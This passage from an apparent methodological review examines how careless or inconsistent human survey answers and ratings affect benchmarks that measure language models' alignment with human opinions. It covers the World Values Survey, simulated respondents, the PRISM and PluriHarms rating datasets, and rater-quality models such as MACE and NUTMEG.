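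The link with entropy can persist even so, because models that state percentages tend to state flat ones. *Speak vs. Know* asked three open models for percentages without naming a country, and compared the results with 66 countries and regions in the World Values Survey. On a scale where 1 means uniform, human answers had an average entropy of 0.77, ranging from 0.66 to 0.89 across countries, while the models' stated percentages averaged between 0.83 and 0.87. (Token probabilities had the opposite problem and bunched on one or two options.)

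For OLMo 3.1, an open model that had seen almost no Mongolian text in training, Mongolia ranked second of the 66. The paper attributes this to Mongolia's answers, which are nearly uniform. The alignment scores, which use Santurkar's formula, show how much of the result any flat distribution would achieve:

| | Mongolia | Myanmar | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform distribution | 0.863 | 0.750 | 0.800 |
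| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.888 | 0.767 | 0.892 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.879 | 0.783 | 0.905 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.875 | 0.772 | 0.906 |

The models' scores for Mongolia are only 0.01 to 0.03 above the uniform distribution's, whereas their scores for the United States are about 0.1 above it. The models improve on the uniform distribution by about the same small amount for Mongolia and Myanmar, so the much higher raw scores for Mongolia don't show that they understand it far better. Reporting the uniform distribution's score for every group is an easy way to show this.

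The paper's remedy is to mix each model's stated percentages with its token probabilities. With the mixture, Mongolia fell in the alignment rankings by an average of 11.3 places across six models, and from second to tenth for OLMo. The paper checked its scores against a separate test of everyday cultural knowledge covering 11 of the countries. In 10 of 12 comparisons, alignment scores from the mixture tracked the models' knowledge of each country better than scores from stated percentages did. This supports the view that flatness had inflated some of the original scores, though 11 countries is a small number.

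The mixture does not address careless answers. The paper counts the mixture's average entropy of 0.73 over three datasets as a success because it is close to the human figure of 0.75. If part of the human figure is noise, a model with lower entropy would be closer to what attentive people think. On the animal-cruelty question, for instance, 10% careless answers raise the entropy from 0.27 to 0.42 on the same scale. The paper was not designed to determine whether Mongolians are unusually divided or some of them answered without reading.

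Model errors are often larger than those from careless respondents. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, put 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA to five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All five changed some of their answers when the researchers reversed the order of the options or asked for the full text of an answer instead of its number. The average shift was often larger than 0.114, the standard deviation of the differences between countries on a scale from 0 to 1. The 10% careless share in the animal-cruelty example moves the human average by 0.046 on the same scale. Before re-scoring a model for noise in the human data, a researcher should check that its answers stay the same when the layout changes.

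### How benchmarks screen the people they use

The data quality of benchmarks built on existing surveys depends mostly on the survey organisation. *Speak vs. Know* treats each group's normalised answer distribution from the original survey as the truth. *Mind the Gap* constructs its human data by recording each choice and applying the demographic weights, and neither step removes careless answers. Any careless answers that Pew or the World Values Survey did not remove before releasing their data therefore remain in the benchmark.

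Researchers make explicit decisions about refusals. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues dropped them from the Pew data, as Santurkar and colleagues had done, whereas *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* keeps "Refused" as part of the distribution in its Jensen–Shannon scores. Refusals are recorded in the data, but an option ticked at random looks like any other answer unless the survey included a check.

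The choice of questions can also add noise. To build their test set from GlobalOpinionQA, Meister and colleagues kept the 100 questions on which pairs of countries differed most. Their OpinionQA questions came from a pool on which demographic groups often disagree. This makes sense for testing whether a model can tell groups apart. But groups can also appear to differ because one has a larger share of careless respondents, and choosing the questions with the largest recorded differences favours those where this has happened.

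Researchers who collect new human data have to screen it for careless answers themselves. Meister and colleagues asked 346 annotators how likely they were to read each of 26 books from a set of 235. Each book received about 38 ratings, which the researchers split by party or by sex. If the groups were of equal size, one careless annotator would supply about a twentieth of a group's answers for each book they rated.

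For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, to rate AI responses for use in training. They report using attention checks, but their account of recruitment does not give the number who failed. With that number, and the answers with and without the people who failed, other researchers could re-score a model using an estimate of the share of careless participants instead of an assumption.

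## Simulated survey respondents and the spread they lack

In the benchmarks in the previous section, a model estimates what share of a group gives each answer. Other researchers have the model play one person at a time. They give it a short profile, have it fill in a questionnaire as that person, and repeat this for many profiles. The simulated people's answers usually vary less than real people's. But real surveys also contain careless answers, so part of the missing spread may be noise.

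### Thirty employees and 31 models

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, used a 2020 online survey in which 263 Lithuanian employees answered 68 questions about their work, mostly on five-point scales. They gave 37 language models the profiles of 100 of these people. Each profile listed facts such as age, education, job and how relevant recent changes at work were to the person. The models then answered all 68 questions as each person.

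The simulated answers varied too little. Within one questionnaire, the standard deviation of a person's answers averaged 1.19 scale points for real people and 0.79 for simulated people. On a score that combines five kinds of similarity to the human data, the best model scored 0.81. A statistical method with no language model, fitted to the answers of the other 163 employees, scored 0.82, and the real answers of the same 100 people scored 0.89.

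To see how consistent the models were, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė had 31 of them answer 20 times for each of 30 employees. They report one item in detail, "I don't like changes", where 5 is the strongest agreement. Eight employees chose 1, thirteen chose 2, eight chose 3 and one chose 4, for a mean of 2.07 and a standard deviation of 0.83. For each model, they averaged the 20 answers for each simulated person and calculated the standard deviation of those averages. It was below the human figure for 29 of the 31 models and averaged 0.55. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini chose 2 in 552 of its 560 answers. Its mean of 1.99 was close to the human mean, but its answers differed very little between people.

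### How much of the gap could be noise

Suppose that attentive people average 2.07 on a five-point item with a standard deviation of 0.70, and that 10% of all answers are random and spread evenly over the options. By the variance formula given earlier, the recorded variance is

0.9 × 0.70² + 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 0.1 × (2.07 − 3)² = 0.72

and the recorded standard deviation is 0.85. A model with a standard deviation of 0.55 would then seem to fall 0.30 short of people, when it is only 0.15 short of the people who read the question. Noise would account for half of its apparent shortfall.

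Fewer of the 30 real answers could be random, since nobody chose 5 and only one person chose 4. The standard deviation stays at or above 0.73 no matter which three employees a researcher removes. If a tenth of the employees answered carelessly, that could therefore explain at most about a third of the gap between 0.83 and 0.55. To close the gap, the researcher would have to remove at least nine people, for example everyone who answered 3 or 4.

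Attentive people's answers also vary from day to day, which makes the comparison with models uneven. The human figure comes from one answer per person, whereas the models' figure comes from averages of 20 answers, which smooth out momentary variation. The averaging makes little difference, because the models' repeated answers for one simulated person had a standard deviation of only 0.21. Adding that back raises the models' figure from 0.55 to about 0.59.

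It could make more difference for the employees, whom nobody asked a second time. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė instead cite a human test–retest reliability of 0.78 from published studies. At that value, the lasting differences between the employees would have a standard deviation of 0.83 × √0.78, or 0.73. But they compare the 0.78 with scores built from several items, and a single item is usually less reliable. At a reliability of 0.44, the standard deviation would be 0.55, the same as the average model's. This item alone therefore can't show how much lasting difference between people the models miss.

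Results from the whole questionnaire are harder to attribute to noise. Someone who answered all 68 items at random would have a standard deviation of about 1.6 across their answers. If a tenth of the employees did this, the standard deviations of the others would still average about 1.14, far above the models' 0.79. Real people also chose an endpoint of the scale in 27% of their answers, compared with 4% for a subset of six models. If a tenth of people answered at random, that would account for about one point of this 23-point gap.

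Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė tried to correct the shortfall by telling the six models to use the full scale and vary their answers as a real person naturally would. The share of answers at the ends of the scale rose only to 10%. Showing the models the complete answers of three real employees made almost no difference.

### Spread attached to the wrong people

On the item about change, the models' average answer for a simulated person had a mean correlation of 0.05 with the answer of the real person behind the profile, and the highest for any model was 0.26. Noise in the human answers weakens such a correlation, but even if the item's reliability is as low as 0.44, a perfect prediction of everyone's lasting opinion would still correlate with their recorded answers at 0.66, the square root of the reliability.

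Most of the spread in the models' answers followed one detail in the profile, the person's rating of how relevant the changes at work were to them. The less relevant the changes, the more the simulated person disliked change, with an average correlation of −0.72. Among the 263 real employees, the correlation was −0.14. Noise would have to make up about 80% of the variance in both the answers and the relevance ratings to shrink a true correlation of −0.72 to −0.14.

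A model can have plenty of spread and still misrepresent people, as Google's Gemini 3 Flash did. Its standard deviation on this item was 0.95, larger than the human one, so a score that compares only the two spreads would rate it well. But its answers had a correlation of −0.94 with the relevance ratings and −0.10 with the real answers. One 29-year-old woman, who had rated the changes as highly relevant, reported the strongest dislike of change in the group, a 4. The model answered 2 for her nineteen times and 1 once.

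In a follow-up, *Probable but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) treated the 20 repeated answers as a forecast of what the real person had said. They scored each forecast by how far its probabilities were from the person's actual answer. Their baseline used the same forecast for every person, the answer frequencies of the 163 employees outside the test group. All 31 models scored 41% to 104% worse than this baseline, with a median of 57%.

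The models' forecasts were too narrow, with a median entropy of about 0.5 bits, compared with 2.0 bits for the baseline. For every model, the pooled answers of all the simulated people predicted each real person's answers better than the model's simulation of that person did.

The models predicted individuals poorly partly because the profiles contained little useful information. When Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė fitted a regression to the profiles and answers of the 163 real employees, it improved on the baseline by only 1.0%. No model could have predicted individuals' answers to these questions well from facts such as age and job. But the models also erred by making their answers depend on the profile much more than real people's answers do.

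Newer models did not do better. The follow-up added 11 models released after the first audit, and in five of ten product lines the newest release scored below an earlier one by more than chance would explain. The follow-up also showed that the overall score can't separate the best models from real people at a sample size of 100. When the 100 employees served as the reference, a second sample of 100 real people scored 0.79 on average and the best model scored 0.84.

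### Randomness in place of differences between people

If a model's simulated answers lack spread, a researcher can add it by making them more random. The added spread resembles careless responding because it is unrelated to who the simulated person is.

*One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2024) distinguishes differences between people from inconsistency in each person's answers. In its experiment, people chose the colour they associated with each of 199 words, and did so twice. A person's two choices were usually closer to each other than to other people's choices, so much of the variation came from real differences between people. Someone who clicked at random would differ from themselves as much as from anyone else. The researchers then tested ten open models, raising the randomness of their answers or giving them personas, and none reached human-like diversity.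 Colour associations are very different from moral values, but the same comparison works for any question that people answer twice.

Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, applied a similar idea to political opinions. They simulated the respondents of three American surveys, giving each one an age, gender, race, education, party and ideology. In two of the surveys, most of the human respondents had been asked the same questions twice, in one case ten days apart. For the third, they took their measure of human consistency from an older panel with a two-year gap between rounds.

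The simulated people followed their party too closely. Their answers on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as those in the human samples. Random answers weaken the correlations in human data, which can make a model look over-correlated. But if they leave an item's mean and variance unchanged, 10% of random answers lower its correlations by only 10%. To explain even the smallest gap, 1.6 times, about 37% of people would have to answer at random.

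The spread of opinion within each party was also too small. A model that reproduced the attentive people in the hypothetical above would have 0.70 / 0.85, or 83%, of the recorded standard deviation. Alibaba's open model Qwen had 83% to 91% of the human spread within parties, a shortfall that noise could explain. Noise on that scale can't explain the results for Google's open model Gemma, which had 56% to 63%, or OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, which had 41% on the one survey where the researchers tested it. Qwen's figure was higher partly because of its own randomness, since two answers for the same simulated person agreed less often than a real person's two answers did.

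Bang and colleagues then tried the usual remedies, which include a higher temperature (a setting that makes a model's choices more random), instructions to avoid party stereotypes, and invented life stories. On Qwen, these brought the correlations closer to the human ones, but the simulated people's test–retest reliability was only 33% to 59% of the human level. Real respondents switched sides of the scale's midpoint in 8.1% of cases over ten days, while simulated ones did so in 15% to 18%. When the researchers forced most of these simulated people to answer consistently, the correlations moved away from the human ones again, because the remedies had worked by adding noise.

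The researchers' own method gives each simulated person lasting traits, such as how closely they follow politics, how much they care about tradition, and whether they are more conservative on taxes than others in their party. With these traits, the Qwen personas reached 95% of human reliability, and their correlations were closer to the human ones than those of any other persona type that was made equally consistent. Their error was still about one and a half times that between two samples of real people. With GPT-6.1 Sol, the method helped when the researchers corrected the answers to match the survey's overall totals but not when they corrected them party by party.

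The same trade-off appears in the October follow-up. It also tested 14 "decision models", which return a probability for each point of the scale instead of a written answer. When Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė drew each answer at random from those probabilities, the answer shares on single items came much closer to the human ones, but the correlations between items became less like the human ones in all 14 models. A benchmark that scores each question separately would show only the improvement in answer shares.

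### Dividing by a person's agreement with themselves

The agreement ceiling described at the start comes from how often two different people agree. If researchers can ask the same people twice, they can use each person's own consistency as the ceiling:

normalised score = model's agreement with the person ÷ person's agreement with themselves

A score of 1 means the model predicts a person's answer as well as the person's own earlier answer does. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė describe how Park and colleagues used this kind of score for simulations of 1,052 Americans. Simulations built from interviews came close to matching people's own consistency, and those built only from demographic facts did worse.

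Dividing a model's score by the ceiling is fair if people's inconsistency is what limits the model. It gives a misleading result when people answer carelessly or change their minds between rounds. Suppose attentive people repeat their answer to a five-option question 80% of the time, and a model matches their first answer 60% of the time. The table shows what happens if a tenth of respondents behave differently.

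| The other tenth of respondents | People's agreement with themselves | Model's agreement with first answers | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Also attentive | 80% | 60% | 0.75 |
| Answer at random in both rounds | 74% | 56% | 0.76 |
| Answer at random in the second round only | 74% | 60% | 0.81 |
| Tick their own habitual box in both rounds | 82% | 56% | 0.68 |
| Sincerely change their minds | 72% | 60% | 0.83 |

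Random answers lower the ceiling, which is how often people repeat their own answers, because a random answerer does so only 20% of the time. If people are careless in both rounds, the model's agreement with them also falls, and the two drops almost cancel out. If they are careless only in the second round, perhaps from boredom, only the ceiling falls, so the model scores better relative to it. Straight-liners who tick the same box in both rounds agree with themselves perfectly, which keeps the ceiling high, but the model can match their answers only by chance. High test–retest agreement therefore doesn't prove that people read the questions.

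A sincere change of mind lowers the ceiling as much as noise does, even though the person considered the question both times. People will change their minds more often when the gap between rounds is longer. When the gap is short, they may remember their earlier answers, which can raise the ceiling.

The score can be more misleading if a researcher calculates it for each person and then averages the results. Someone who always answers at random agrees with themselves 20% of the time, and any model matches them just as often, so on average the model would seem to simulate that person perfectly.

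Noise has its largest effect when it enters only the ceiling. Bang and colleagues divide the consistency of the simulated people by the consistency of the real ones, so careless human answers affect only the denominator, which is the ceiling. In the hypothetical item with a mean of 2.07, suppose attentive people's two answers correlate at 0.70. If a careless tenth of respondents answer at random both times, the recorded correlation falls to 0.54. A model with a reliability of 0.54 would then score 1.00, although it has only 77% of the attentive people's consistency. If each careless person instead ticked their own usual box both times, the correlation would rise to 0.82 and the same model would score 0.66.

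The first audit's comparison has the same weakness. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė report that 23 of the 31 models were at least as consistent as the published human figure of 0.78, but that figure may reflect both careless answers and real change. They rightly add that a model can answer consistently without answering like a person. GPT-5.4 mini, for example, almost always answered 2.

Bang and colleagues acknowledge that human retest figures include real changes of opinion and therefore understate how consistent people are. Careless answers would also make people look less consistent. The ten-day panel came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where Jansson and Strimling dropped almost a fifth of their own participants after a strict check. In the panel, answers switched sides of the midpoint between rounds in 8.1% of cases. Two random answers on a seven-point scale fall on opposite sides 37% of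 the time. If a tenth of the panel answered at random in both rounds, they would account for 3.7 of the 8.1 percentage points, and the rate among attentive people would be about 4.9%. The new Qwen personas switched in 7.4% of cases, which is slightly less often than the full panel but would be about one and a half times the attentive rate.

Careless answers could also affect which simulation a researcher picks. Bang and colleagues chose their settings partly by how close the reliability ratio came to 1, penalising simulations that were either less or more consistent than the human panel. If the panel contains careless answers, that rule favours simulated people who are as inconsistent as the whole panel over those who are as consistent as its attentive members.

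## Ratings of AI outputs in PRISM and PluriHarms

Developers also ask people to rate what chatbots write, or what users ask chatbots to write. They use the ratings to evaluate models and in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce responses that people rate highly. Careless ratings can affect how a model behaves as well as how it scores. In two public collections of ratings, PRISM and PluriHarms, some people gave very different scores to the same text or to two versions of the same request.

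### Why researchers treat the ratings as a record of values

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English speakers, born in 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. The researchers asked each person for two conversations about anything, two about their values and two about something controversial in their community. Topics included abortion and the Israel–Palestine conflict. In the opening turn, up to four models replied, and the person scored each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The slider recorded a number from 1 to 100 that the person didn't see. The model with the highest score continued the conversation and gave two replies to score at each later turn.

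PRISM links every score to a profile of the person who gave it, so developers can see whose preferences a model serves. In the representative American sample, the most popular model won only 45% of the opening comparisons that included it. Kirk and colleagues conclude that no single model is likely to satisfy everyone. They acknowledge that the rating slider adds some noise to each person's scores.

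For *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 Americans each rated 150 requests to an AI assistant from 0 (completely benign) to 100 (maximum potential harm). The researchers had a language model write versions of each request at 11 levels of harm, then chose mostly from the middle levels, where they expected people to disagree. They treat the disagreement as evidence of how people's understanding of harm differs, not as noise to average away.

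Raters' traits explain little of that disagreement. Traits such as education, politics and experience of online abuse accounted for 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% when the researchers included combinations of traits. Predictions by GPT-4.1 are better evidence that people differ in lasting ways. When the model saw one person's ratings of 100 requests, it predicted that person's ratings of the other 50 with an average error of 19.6 points, compared with 25.4 when it saw the group's average ratings. However, a person's habit of choosing high numbers would improve the predictions as much as a considered view would.

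### Finding repeats that nobody planned

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, ask whether such ratings reflect preferences at all. Neither dataset deliberately repeats questions, so they looked for pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated, using software to measure how similar the prompts were in meaning. On a scale where 1 means identical, they required a similarity of 0.9 in PRISM and 0.7 in PluriHarms, where nobody rated the same prompt twice. They counted a pair as inconsistent if the two ratings were at least 15 points apart, which is about one standard deviation of the differences within a person.

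By this measure, 136 of 683 PRISM pairs (19.9%) and 240 of 673 PluriHarms pairs (35.7%) were inconsistent. Both figures include differences that a careful rater should show. For example, 135 of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs had identical prompts, but in 70 of those the model's responses differed, and people may reasonably prefer one response to another.

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the typical PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56% of similar pairs. That figure appears to come from a larger pool of 43,933 pairs. Pairing the replies that each person scored together in the 8,011 opening turns would give at most 48,066 pairs, so this pool probably consists mostly of different replies to the same prompt. PRISM asks people to give such replies different scores.

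The 673 PluriHarms pairs come from 100 people's ratings of only seven pairs of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that three of the seven made the same request in different words, and that the other four differed in ways that should affect the rating. One of the four, for example, sets a question about how a school records grades against a question about the personal details it keeps on pupils. On these four, raters gave the worse prompt a score more than 15 points higher in 106 cases, exactly as the researchers expected. Those 106 make up 44% of the 240 "inconsistencies". (The paper's main text defines the categories for these pairs differently, but only the appendix's definitions fit the totals.)

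The three pairs that make the same request are the better test:

| Subject of both prompts | Average ratings | 16 to 30 points apart | More than 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 6.0% | 5.0% |
| Reverse-engineering an app to find its weaknesses | 48.2 and 49.3 | 14.4% | 22.2% |
| Overriding safety systems in a nuclear reactor | 79.6 and 64.7 | 17.6% | 24.2% |

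Overall, a person's two ratings of these pairs differed by more than 15 points 29% of the time, and one person rated the two reactor prompts 100 and 0. If people disagree with themselves this much, no model could eliminate all of GPT-4.1's 19.6-point error, just as retest ceilings limit the accuracy of simulated respondents.

### Forty-four exact repeats

In PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues narrowed the 136 inconsistent pairs to 44 in which one person had scored the same response from the same model to the same prompt twice. The two scores differed by 15 to 90 points, and by 35 on average. The researchers sorted the 44 pairs into four groups by judging the content of each exchange, the quality of the response and the pattern of scores.

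The researchers classed 25 pairs (57%) as "non-attitudes", meaning answers with no opinion behind them. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. They classed 14 (32%) as constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever seems important at the time. For example, one person scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other. Four pairs (9%) looked like mistakes, such as a score of 47 for a response that only repeated the prompt. The last pair concerned a political statement, and the researchers took it to reflect a real but unsettled view.

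The 57% doesn't show how common such answers are, because the researchers left out exact repeats that received similar scores. It also doesn't separate careless people from people without an opinion, since the label depends largely on the topic. The researchers labelled all 18 inconsistent pairs about greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as non-attitudes, along with seven of the eight about facts, but none of the 18 on other topics. Someone who moved the slider at random would therefore be labelled as having a non-attitude about "Hello", having a constructed preference about Kanye West and making a mistake on the repeated prompt. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that their labels are interpretations and that they can't observe what people were thinking.

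The size of the differences suggests that most of these people were not answering at random. Two random scores at least 15 points apart differ by 43 points on average, while the researchers found an average difference of 35.

PRISM's procedure may explain some of the differences. People scored opening replies side by side, so a plain greeting might get a low score next to livelier ones and a high score next to worse ones. Because the top-scoring model continued the conversation, people could also use the slider to choose which model to talk to. Four of the nine exact repeats that the paper describes include a score of exactly 50. If the slider started in the middle, some of these scores could come from people who never moved it. That is a guess, but the public data could help test these explanations because they include which responses appeared together and how often people scored exactly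 50.

Only four of the 44 pairs concerned contested values, so the exact repeats are much better evidence about how people score small talk than about whether their moral and political views are stable.

### Stricter ratings from more consistent people

Ghafouri and colleagues used a different measure to test whether inconsistency changes the overall verdict on what is harmful. Three language models sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes such as privacy and self-harm, and the researchers kept only the labels all three agreed on. The inconsistency ratio for each rater and theme is the variance of the person's ratings within the theme divided by the variance expected in a random selection of that person's ratings. It is near 0 if the person rates everything in a theme alike and near 1 if the theme makes no difference to their ratings.

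Raters with ratios below the median gave harm ratings 13.19 points higher on average than the rest, and the correlation between a rater's ratio and average harm rating was −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency makes ratings more permissive. They add that filtering out inconsistent raters flips the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts.

Their appendix suggests a smaller effect. They simulated panels of five raters, used a rating of 50 as the threshold for "harmful", and compared the majority verdicts of different groups. Using only the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%), and using only the less consistent half changed it on 11. Together that is 28 prompts, or 18.7%, which may be where the headline figure comes from.

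A small panel's verdict can also change by chance. If 55% of a large group call a request harmful, the majority of a random panel of five will call it harmless 41% of the time, even if every rater is consistent. PluriHarms consists mostly of borderline requests, so the 17 flips mean little without an estimate of how many verdicts would flip if the researchers dropped half the raters at random.

### Testing the carelessness explanation

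Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inconsistency is not mainly due to inattention, because it persists among people who passed attention checks and varies with the wording and subject of the prompt. They also found that demographic and psychological traits barely predict a person's inconsistency ratio, so they argue that a few identifiable bad raters are not responsible for it.

The attention checks in PluriHarms are good at catching people who are careless throughout. Three items, placed at random points, told participants to give a rating within a set range, such as 40 to 60, and the researchers excluded the eight of 108 people who failed any of them. With ranges that wide, someone rating at random would pass all three less than 1% of the time. But someone who rated a fifth of the prompts at random would pass about 60% of the time. That matters because people may lose focus during a long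 session, and the median session lasted 65 minutes.

The evidence about wording is stronger. Someone rating at random gives scores more than 30 points apart on about half of all pairs. Only 5% of people gave scores that far apart on the Goldman Sachs pair, so random raters can make up no more than about a tenth of the sample. A tenth would be enough to produce about a fifth of the large differences on the reactor and app pairs. Li and colleagues also added six control prompts, three plainly harmful and three plainly harmless, which give a similar limit. The harmless ones averaged 6.6, so random raters could make up at most 13% of the sample if their scores averaged 50.

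Skimming is harder to rule out. A rater can tell at a glance that a question about Goldman Sachs executives is harmless, but must read carefully to see that two technical requests about a reactor ask for the same thing. Skimming would therefore produce the pattern that Ghafouri and colleagues take as evidence against inattention. So would careful reading by someone who doesn't know what boron does in a reactor, as they suggest. Some raters may also have seen a real difference between the two prompts. The version that mentions "ignoring alarms" averaged 15 points higher, and random ratings would not favour one version so consistently.

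The demographic result is weak evidence about carelessness. Careless people can be of any age or income, and the inconsistency ratio is poor at finding people who rate at random, because their ratio would be close to 1 and the baseline in the researchers' statistical model is already 0.87.

Random ratings also can't explain much of the 13-point gap, although they would contribute to it by pulling the ratings of clearly harmful prompts down towards 50. The 14 prompts in the seven pairs had an average rating of only 55, so if the rest of the dataset is similar, even a group of only random raters would be about five points below the others.

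Strict raters are a more plausible explanation for the rest, because their ratings often reach the top of the scale. Someone who rates everything between 90 and 100 cannot record a 15-point difference. The inconsistency ratio partly corrects for this by comparing people with themselves, but it does not correct for people who reach the top of the scale only in some themes.

Suppose ten requests are numbered from least to most harmful, with 1 to 5 in one theme and 6 to 10 in another. A strict rater gives 100 to requests 6 to 10 and 0 to the others. A lenient rater gives 100 only to requests 9 and 10. Both read carefully and apply a fixed rule. The strict rater has an average rating of 50 and a ratio of 0, because their ratings never vary within a theme. The lenient rater has an average rating of 20 and an average ratio of about 0.8, because their ratings vary within the more harmful theme.

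With different themes, the strict rater could come out as the less consistent one. The example therefore shows that the PluriHarms result could arise without carelessness, but doesn't prove that it comes from strictness. If the result did arise that way, filtering by this ratio would remove lenient people from the data. Dropping the less consistent half would raise the average harm rating by about 6.6 points, and a model scored against the filtered data would have to be stricter to do well.

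### Data that would separate the explanations

Each explanation predicts something different about the less consistent raters:

| Explanation | Obviously harmful and harmless prompts | The same borderline prompt twice | Time spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| They rate at random | Averages move towards 50 at both ends | Unrelated scores | Short |
| They skim | Mostly sensible scores | Scores differ, but less if they slow down | Short |
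| They read carefully but have no settled view | Sensible scores | Scores differ even if they slow down | Normal or long |
| They read carefully and are lenient | Sensible scores | Similar, low scores | Normal |

Some of this is possible with the existing data. Researchers could check whether the people who gave the two reactor prompts very different ratings also gave odd ratings to the Goldman Sachs prompts and the six controls. Li and colleagues showed each person the prompts in a random order. If that order was recorded, researchers could also check whether people rated pairs less consistently late in the session, as expected if they got tired.

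Researchers would need new data to tell raters who skim from raters who lack settled views. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each person's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat and at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. In their example, adding 500 repeats to 10,000 ratings raises the cost from $5,000 to $5,250. The repeats should include both obvious and borderline prompts, because carelessness affects both, whereas a lack of settled views should affect mostly the borderline ones. An experiment that gave some raters shorter sessions and more time would then show how much of the inconsistency comes from haste.

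### Unread questions and unsettled views

*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) divides disagreement between raters into noise, which comes from lapses of attention, unclear instructions and mistakes, and signal, which comes from people's beliefs and experiences. If someone reads a response carefully twice and rates it 87 and then 54, the difference doesn't fit easily into either category. The person paid attention, but neither score alone represents a lasting belief.

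To prevent careless ratings, Kraus and Kroll recommend clear instructions, practice rounds, and short tasks or small batches to limit fatigue. If someone still rates without reading, their other ratings are suspect too, so researchers have reason to exclude all of that person's ratings, or at least those from the period when they stopped paying attention.

Excluding people because they have no settled view on one question would be a mistake, since a person with no preference between two greetings may have firm views about abortion. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest dropping exchanges that nobody has opinions about, such as greetings, from preference data, or asking only whether the reply is acceptable. For contested topics, they suggest an "unsure" option and separate ratings for separate qualities. In the Kanye West example, a rater could then score the answer high for balance and low for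 helpfulness, instead of weighing the two differently each time to reach a single score. Researchers who have repeated ratings can also keep both and report the range.

The choice of remedy changes the standard by which a model is judged. Suppose 100 people say whether a request is harmful. Sixty always say yes, 10 always say no, and 30 are equally likely to say either, so 75% of the answers are yes. If the 30 didn't read the request, researchers should remove them, which leaves 60 yes answers out of 70, or 86%. If the 30 read it and couldn't decide, 75% accurately describes how the group answers, and removing them would exaggerate the consensus. A model that says yes 75% of the time is 11 points off in the first case and exactly right in the second. Researchers can't tell which case applies from a single round of ratings.

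## Telling careless raters from minority views

When researchers have only one round of ratings, they often look for careless raters by checking who disagrees with the majority. Careless raters disagree often, but so do sincere raters with unusual views, so a filter based on disagreement removes both. The remaining data look cleaner because the remaining raters agree. A model that gives only the majority view will then score well, which defeats the purpose of collecting varied ratings.

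### Models with one right answer per item

Older statistical models of rater skill were designed for tasks where each item has one correct label. Dawid and Skene's 1979 model estimates the correct labels and each rater's error rates together. It gives more weight to raters who match the likely labels, and their votes then help determine which labels are likely.

MACE, a widely used successor from 2013, has a simpler account of error. On each item, a rater either gives the true answer, with probability θ, or "spams", meaning that the answer comes from the rater's habits and has nothing to do with the item. If the true answer is T, the probability that the rater answers *a* is

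P(a) = θ·[a = T] + (1 − θ)·ξ(a)

where [a = T] is 1 if *a* is the true answer and 0 otherwise. θ is the rater's competence, and ξ describes their habits when spamming, such as always ticking "no" or choosing evenly among the options. The formula has no term for someone who reads the item and sincerely disagrees, so MACE counts that person's answers as spam.

Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, tested how much this matters. They needed data in which the careless raters were still present and labelled, and found only two suitable datasets among 22. One is DICES-350, in which 123 people rated the safety of 350 chatbot conversations and the dataset's creators flagged 19 of the raters as low-quality. The other is a survey of 207 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, 40 of whom were flagged. The researchers scored every rater with MACE, with average agreement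 with other raters, and with CrowdTruth, which makes some allowance for ambiguous items. They then removed the lowest scorers a few at a time.

The methods often removed people who disagreed and left the flagged raters in place. On the Mechanical Turk data, none of them classified raters more accurately than removing nobody would have. On DICES, MACE and the agreement measure beat removing nobody only when they removed a few people, and they did best at 2% to 4%. Removing more moved the average ratings away from those of the unflagged raters. CrowdTruth reduced the variety of answers fastest.

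Fleisig and colleagues therefore recommend removing under 5% of raters by these methods. For DICES, that means at most six people, so at least 13 of the 19 flagged raters would stay even if every removal were correct. Those 13 would make up about 11% of the remaining raters, close to the 10% careless share in the animal-cruelty example.

Most flagged raters answered much like everyone else. Those who stood out gave unusually uniform answers, whereas many filters look for erratic ones. These filters can miss someone who always ticks the most common answer, because that person may agree with other raters quite often. But the uniformity found in the DICES data partly reflects how its creators flagged raters, since giving every conversation the same label was one of their criteria.

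### How NUTMEG keeps a group's disagreement

*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) replaces MACE's assumption that each item has one true answer with the assumption that each group of raters has its own, which every member gives when answering carefully. If conservatives consistently rate a joke as harmless and liberals consistently rate it as offensive, the model keeps both answers. A conservative who answers differently from other conservatives across many items is treated as less reliable.

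The model describes how the ratings might have arisen:

1. For each item and each group, draw a true answer, with every option equally likely.
2. For each rater and item, decide whether the rater is spamming. The probability of spamming is 1 − θ, where θ is that rater's competence.
3. If the rater isn't spamming, record their group's true answer.
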